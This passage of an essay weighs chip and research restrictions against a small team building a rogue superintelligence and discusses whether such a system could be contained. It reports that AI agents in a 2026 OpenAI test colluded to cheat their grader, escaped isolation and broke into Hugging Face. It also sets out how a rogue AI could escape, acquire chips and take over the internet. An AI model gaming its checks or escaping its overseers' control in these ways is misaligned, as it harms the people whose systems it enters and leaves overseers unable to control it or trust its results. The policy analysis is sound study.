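A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on *AI 2040*, would let research continue but heavily limit the supply of chips. He thinks the chip limits alone would in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. The 2027 run of the AI Futures Model, in which superintelligence arrives more than 13 years late, gives some support to the lower end of that range. But his estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that governments act early enough.

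Governments could go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines those factories need. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario estimates that the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train a leading model, even if the agreement collapsed and everyone rushed. Scher and colleagues expect rebuilding to take a decade or more. China's experience suggests that these estimates are realistic. Another reader cites a Reuters report that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, completed a prototype of one in China in 2025. It had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. China had been trying since about 2019, with experienced engineers and state money, while the rest of the industry was still running.

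Sceptics think that even drastic measures would gain only a few years. One argues that the world already has enough chips for a vastly superhuman AI, and that researchers will find out how to use them. On this view, ending all production of processors would make the remaining wait only 1.3 to 3 times as long. That adds little if superintelligence is a few years away, but tripling a twenty-year wait would add forty years.

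At the other extreme, a defender of long restrictions thinks governments could keep superintelligence off home computers for more than a hundred years. They would have to stop improvements in both chips and algorithms whenever these might make the problem unmanageable. A simple calculation shows why they would have to stop both. An H100 costs about $30,000, so $2,000 buys roughly a fifteenth of one, which could perform about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year. The table shows how many years it would take before a $2,000 computer could train an AI with a given ability in a year, assuming that any trend that isn't stopped continues at its usual pace.

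| What keeps improving | Ability that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today | Ability that takes 10³⁰ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 11 years | 15 years |
| Methods only | 15 years | 19 years |
| Chips only | 48 years | 62 years |
| Neither | never | never |

The table leaves out memory, which home computers have little of, and the two requirements are again only illustrations. It also assumes that chips can keep improving for half a century, which physical limits may prevent. Even so, the table shows that a ban on research would cause a much longer delay than a ban on better chips, and that a century-long halt would require severe limits on both. The kind of discovery Byrnes expects would make all these waits far shorter.

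The choice between these estimates depends largely on how much algorithmic progress comes from having more chips. If about half of it does, as some supporters of restrictions think, limiting chips also slows algorithmic research. If the important ideas come from theory or small experiments, researchers will keep finding them with the chips they have. Gundlach and colleagues' results support the first view for the years up to 2023, but a chip shortage might change what researchers look for.

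### Would the politics hold?

Even a technically sound restriction lasts only as long as governments keep to it. Astral Codex Ten compares such restrictions with arms control. START and its successor New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was in full operation for barely two years. Plan A therefore aims to use the time quickly and finish within a decade or two.

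If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than before, because chips would have accumulated during the pause. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that leaders who resumed the race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped, and would move correspondingly faster. Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. A small team's long wait would end once the leaders resumed work, because it could copy them again and its lag would again be a matter of years.

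Some readers would rather dismantle the chip industry and wait as long as it takes. One hopes that the great powers might get along as well in a hundred years as France and Germany do now. The AI Futures Project thinks such a plan might be as good as its own or better, but warns that if the rest of the world gives up advanced chips, a covert project with 100,000 of them has a much greater advantage. By 2040 that project might have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The reader replied that countries serious enough to blow up their own factories would also bomb a covert project when they found it.

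Nobody can settle this with a model. But in both views, the main threat to a long halt is a government that leaves the agreement or cheats. The small team becomes the main threat only if the halt lasts until the necessary computing power is cheap everywhere.

### Would it take surveillance of home computers?

If a home computer could eventually train a superintelligence, governments might have to monitor every home computer. Critics of long restrictions consider this unavoidable, and people who favour a halt also take the problem seriously. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They give this as a reason to restrict research early, so that such monitoring never becomes necessary.

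Others who favour a halt give a similar answer. They accept that once people can train a superintelligence on an ordinary laptop, only drastic measures will help. But they argue that chip designers and AI researchers would need years to get there, and that governments can stop that work with rules that hardly affect anyone else. One of them is about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment in AI research would be enough, without pursuing people who work alone. He compares this to nuclear technology, where a strong stigma and a modest inspection system have kept most talent and money away from designing cheaper bombs.

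Nuclear weapons are a weaker precedent for restricting AI than they seem. Physicists have explored using lasers to enrich uranium since the 1970s, and if somebody made the method cheap enough, it could let people produce bomb material with equipment that is hard to monitor. Yet doing the basic research and publishing it seems to be legal everywhere, and a textbook from the 1980s discusses future directions without mentioning the danger. No cheap method has appeared, but that may be due more to physics than to the rules. AI research is also far more tempting than bomb design, because it is useful, potentially very profitable and possible on equipment that many people own. Stopping independent researchers would probably require restricting what they may write and say.

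Another proposal is to build the restriction into the hardware. High-performance chips would run only programs that an authority had approved, much as iPhones and game consoles run only software with an approved digital signature. Supporters say most people would hardly notice. Critics reply that no law forces anybody to use a locked phone, and that people who dislike one can buy an unrestricted computer. A legal requirement would also apply to many more people than nuclear inspections do. Restricting only specialised AI chips would be much less intrusive, but it would leave out ordinary processors, which are also getting faster. One sceptic expects that in about 15 years almost any serious computing cluster, such as those film studios use to render animation, will be able to train something better than today's leading models.

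Governments might also use the time to develop computers that can prove they aren't running a forbidden program without revealing anything else about what their owners do. If that works, a long halt would require less surveillance than critics fear. But these computers are still at an early stage, and replacing the world's computers with them would take many years.

All these milder measures have to be in place before the danger reaches home computers. Under the table's assumptions, steady progress would give governments at least ten years to prepare, and longer if they slowed research. A sudden discovery might leave them no time. One defender of the milder approach says that if such a breakthrough were likely enough, it might justify giving up substantial civil liberties in advance. He doesn't think the evidence supports that yet, and would start with the milder measures.

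## Could a rogue system built by a small team be contained?

If the restrictions fail or run out and a small team builds a superintelligence, that by itself harms nobody. The system still has to escape its makers' control, find computers to run on and survive other people's attempts to stop it. Its chances depend mostly on how much computing power it needs and on whether anyone else has a superintelligence by then.

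### Rogue on purpose or by accident

Some developers might release such a system deliberately. Few people want to destroy the world, but some have come close to wanting that. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, believed that the end of the world was near, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. In 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an automated program built on GPT-4, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It did little except search the web and post on Twitter, and it may have been a joke, but setting it up took almost no skill or money.

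Other makers would lose control of their system by accident, because they had failed to align it (make it pursue the goals they intended). Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, gives a mild example in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* An AI told to collect data may break into websites to get more, because it lacks the common sense a person would use to fill in what the instruction leaves out. Such accidents seem the greater danger, since far more people want a useful superintelligence than a murderous one.

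There are reasons to expect small teams to fail at alignment more often than large companies, though nobody has measured this. Bernardi and colleagues point out that some developers leave out safeguards because they can make a product worse, and that such decisions will vary more as the number of developers grows. Checking a system also costs money. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry into about one week of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. The inquiry took six days at the company and roughly $400,000 worth of AI use, 40% of the poorest small team's entire budget. If governments had banned the work, a team that carried on would probably be less cautious than the teams that stopped, and it could hardly invite outside experts to check its system.

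A late team would have some advantages too. It might be able to copy alignment methods that the leading companies had already tested, and it would have less reason to hurry without rivals. These advantages would disappear if the leaders never solved alignment or kept the solution to themselves.

### What a released system would need

To keep running, a released system needs chips and electricity that nobody switches off. It needs more chips to run more copies of itself, and still more for experiments to improve its own design.

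Several experts think that a shortage of chips would limit a rogue system. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that AI agents would need enormous computing power to take over the internet. Advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export, so he thinks the agents would need human help to get many more. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thinks criminals who use AI face the same limit.

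They were responding to a warning from Dario Amodei. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called for the AI industry to slow down (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worries that in 6 to 12 months a large swarm of cooperating AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

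In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, explains why an AI botnet would be harder to sustain than an ordinary one. An ordinary botnet's hijacked devices cost its owner almost nothing to keep, but an AI botnet also needs a model and the computing power to run it. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company behind a commercial model can notice the botnet and cut it off, and if the botnet uses an open-weight model instead, somebody has to pay for the chips.

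The internet's variety is another obstacle. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that it consists of many networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers, so no single flaw or switch would give an attacker control of all of it. Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would work, and the literal version of his warning has little support among the security experts these reporters interviewed, though a milder version has much more. Vardi says an attack needn't reach the whole internet to be a disaster, and Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage.

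The experts were talking about AI systems of the next year or so. A superintelligence would be much less constrained, because it could pay for its own chips. The 13 H100s that hold a model the size of Kimi K3 rent for about $36 an hour, and a system that outperformed the best human lawyers and programmers could earn far more than that through honest work. If each set of chips earned twice its rent, the system could double the number of sets every month and have about a thousand, or 13,000 chips, after ten months. It would then run into the problem Thickstun describes, because there may not be enough chips to rent, and suppliers might start asking who the customer was.

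Cheaper computing would make a rogue system even harder to contain, since running a model takes only about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it. If a team could train a superintelligence on ten trillion tokens for $10 million, it could generate thirty trillion tokens with the model for the same money, or about 33 cents per million. One copy writing fifty tokens a second around the clock would cost about $1.40 a day, or perhaps several times that, since chips work less efficiently when they generate text. So if known methods ever become cheap enough for a small team to build a superintelligence, it will also be cheap to run. On Byrnes's view, in which one gaming card is enough to run a superintelligence, millions of privately owned computers could host it, and a shortage of data-centre chips would hardly matter.

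Laws that rely on a company's power to switch off its models would not help much either. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. But thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that it applies only above fairly large dollar thresholds, so many small teams would probably be exempt. A company also could not switch off a copy running on somebody else's computers.

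### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence about loss of control comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its agents could hack by giving tens of thousands of them practice problems, some of which were impossible by mistake. It meant to keep each agent isolated, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and organised joint projects to cheat the program that graded them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn more about how the grading worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

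Nobody had asked the agents to do this. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months by then, and had gained access to a computer cluster inside OpenAI.

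The conditions were unusual in some ways. OpenAI had switched off the safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous behaviour, to measure the agents' full hacking ability. OpenAI also says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to release. But a small team would have little such protection either. It could run a downloaded model without classifiers, and its own superintelligence would start out as an untested prototype.

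The incident is much weaker evidence that a rogue system could survive by itself, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who described them as a small society "living in its infrastructure". The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. None of the agents had to find another source of chips, which a system without a rich host would have to do first.

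Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. She has in mind a takeover that starts inside an AI company, which would unknowingly keep supplying hidden agents on its machines with chips and more capable models until the agents controlled its research. A small team could not give a rogue system comparable resources. Even the richest team could buy only about 3,300 H100s with its whole budget, so its system would have to escape to get more, and somebody might notice each attempt.

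### Does it help that the small team comes late?

A small team that copies the leaders will release its system into a world that already has stronger ones, since cheaper computing improves the leaders' systems too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the most detailed case that strong defenders could cope. His essay responds to *AI 2027*, whose darker ending has the leading AI kill almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republishes the essay with Kokotajlo's replies.

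Buterin accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. He argues that in a world where AI has cured cancer and ageing, people should also have far better protection against disease. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant tests by a factor of 3 and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a measles outbreak would die out or barely sustain itself.

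He also expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because software companies will use AI to find flaws in their programs before releasing them. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have their own AI that warns them when a more capable one is trying to deceive them. None of this guarantees a clean victory, but he thinks a good chance of failure would deter a powerful AI from attacking at all. That deterrent would work poorly on a small team's system, which would have no established position to lose.

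The rest of his argument fits a small team better than the scenario he wrote about. He says defence is hopeless only if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, and a small team that starts late would be behind. His defences also require that the rogue AI doesn't already run the police and the army, can't disable every country's computers at once, and doesn't control what people read. In *AI 2027* the rogue AI has the trust of the American government and could plausibly do all three, but a system that has just escaped from thirty people's rented servers could not.

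Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defence with AI, but he still thinks it may be tolerable for less powerful AIs to be untrustworthy, as long as the most powerful ones at any time can be trusted. He fears that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. By the same reasoning, a small team's system years behind friendly ones should lose badly.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lead in AI ability matters little, because factories, sensors and other physical equipment take years to build. If he is right, such a lead helps less than Kokotajlo thinks, whoever has it. But slow construction would hurt a newly escaped system most, since it would start with no factories.

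All this assumes the leaders' systems are aligned. Kokotajlo doubts they will be, because he expects proper alignment to delay a company by more than three months, which is longer than a company in a close race can spare. If the first superintelligences are rogue, a small team's later one will make little difference. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thinks several such systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

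Defenders also have to build and install their defences before they need them. Yudkowsky answered the optimists by asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. The technology existed, but nobody did it in time. Defenders may not even recognise an attack at first, because it could look like an ordinary computer failure. After computer failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence was responsible, though he was almost certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

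Bernardi and colleagues give a more general account of how society could adapt to dangerous AI that it can't prevent. Society can make harmful use harder or deter it, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. To protect power grids, for instance, governments could agree to prosecute attackers across borders, utilities could use AI to defend their networks, and engineers could prepare spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. Bernardi and colleagues compare this with road accidents, which rose as cars spread and later fell as people introduced speed limits and safety campaigns. But society survived those accidents and had decades to learn from them. Repair plans would help people recover from a blackout caused by a rogue system, but wouldn't help if the system had already taken control.

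### When being stronger doesn't help

Being stronger than an attacker protects a defender only if a defence against the attack exists. The United States has had one of the world's two strongest militaries since 1945, and it still can't reliably stop a large missile attack. It depends instead on deterrence, which works because few states have such missiles and those states have something to lose.

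In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology that destructive became easy to get. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white or grey, representing inventions that are useful or have mixed effects, but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if people had been able to make them from household materials. Bostrom hypothesises that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw a black ball, and that civilisation will then almost certainly be devastated unless it has become much better at policing individuals and coordinating between states.

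When millions of people can use a technology, the argument holds even if only a tiny fraction of them have destructive aims.

Attackers might keep an advantage because they need to breach only one of many systems. If a country depends on 1,000 vital systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding a determined attack, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. Whether this matters depends on how much damage a single failure does. A country whose vital systems are separate and varied, as Misra says the internet is, can lose one and repair it, but defences must be nearly perfect if a single breach can destroy everything.

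This is also where Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree most directly about policy. Buterin would rather strengthen everyone's defences ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers. He distrusts the solution people usually draw from Bostrom, a dominant power that watches everyone, because a rogue AI could take over the surveillance system. Kokotajlo agrees that defence is better when it is available, but he thinks superintelligence will call for something similar to how we deal with murder, which is mainly by catching murderers, since nobody can make whole populations wear body armour.

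Governments could try to stop small teams from building a rogue superintelligence by keeping the ingredients away from terrorists and reckless developers, as they already do with fissile material and the precursors of chemical weapons. They could similarly track advanced chips by recording who owns them, stopping smugglers and building in features that reveal a chip's location. Even rival governments have a reason to cooperate, because none of them wants terrorists to have a superintelligence. These controls would also make it harder for an escaped system to find chips. However, like other limits on chips, they work only while a dangerous system needs specialised hardware.

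### If no defender has a superintelligence

Restrictions on AI could make a rogue system harder to contain, because they could let the small team reach superintelligence first. If governments have stopped everyone else short of superintelligence, the team's system would be the most powerful AI in the world, which Kokotajlo says must not be rogue. One actor would also be far ahead of the rest, and Buterin says defence is hopeless in that case.

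The defenders would still have far more AI systems than the small team. Under Plan A they would have about 100 million chips for AI research and AI systems as good as the best human experts. On Carlsmith's estimate that a human-level mind needs two or three H100s, those chips could run about 40 million such systems. The richest small team's 3,300 chips could run about 1,300 copies of a superintelligence, if each copy needed no more computing than a human-level mind. Nobody knows which side would win. Larger numbers don't always make up for less skill. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. But the two sides in that game started with equal resources, whereas the defenders here would start with nearly all the resources.

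A stricter halt, such as the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, would leave defenders with weaker AI but give a rogue system fewer places to run. If nearly all advanced chips were in monitored buildings, the system couldn't easily rent or steal thousands of them, and the experts' argument about scarce computing power would be much stronger than it is today. The halt would protect well against a superintelligence that needed a large cluster, but hardly at all against one that could run on a home computer.

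A halt also gives people time to prepare. Buterin favours slowing down for this reason, and thinks superintelligence in thirty years would be safer than in ten. Governments could use the time to provide cleaner air, more secure software and spare power equipment, none of which requires a superintelligence. They would have to keep paying for these defences through decades without an incident, which is politically difficult.

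If a rogue system appeared, governments would be tempted to lift the ban and build their own superintelligence to fight it. They would have the chips to do so quickly, at least under Plan A. But unless researchers had solved alignment during the halt, governments might not be able to control the new system either, and they would have even less time to make it safe than the companies had before the ban.
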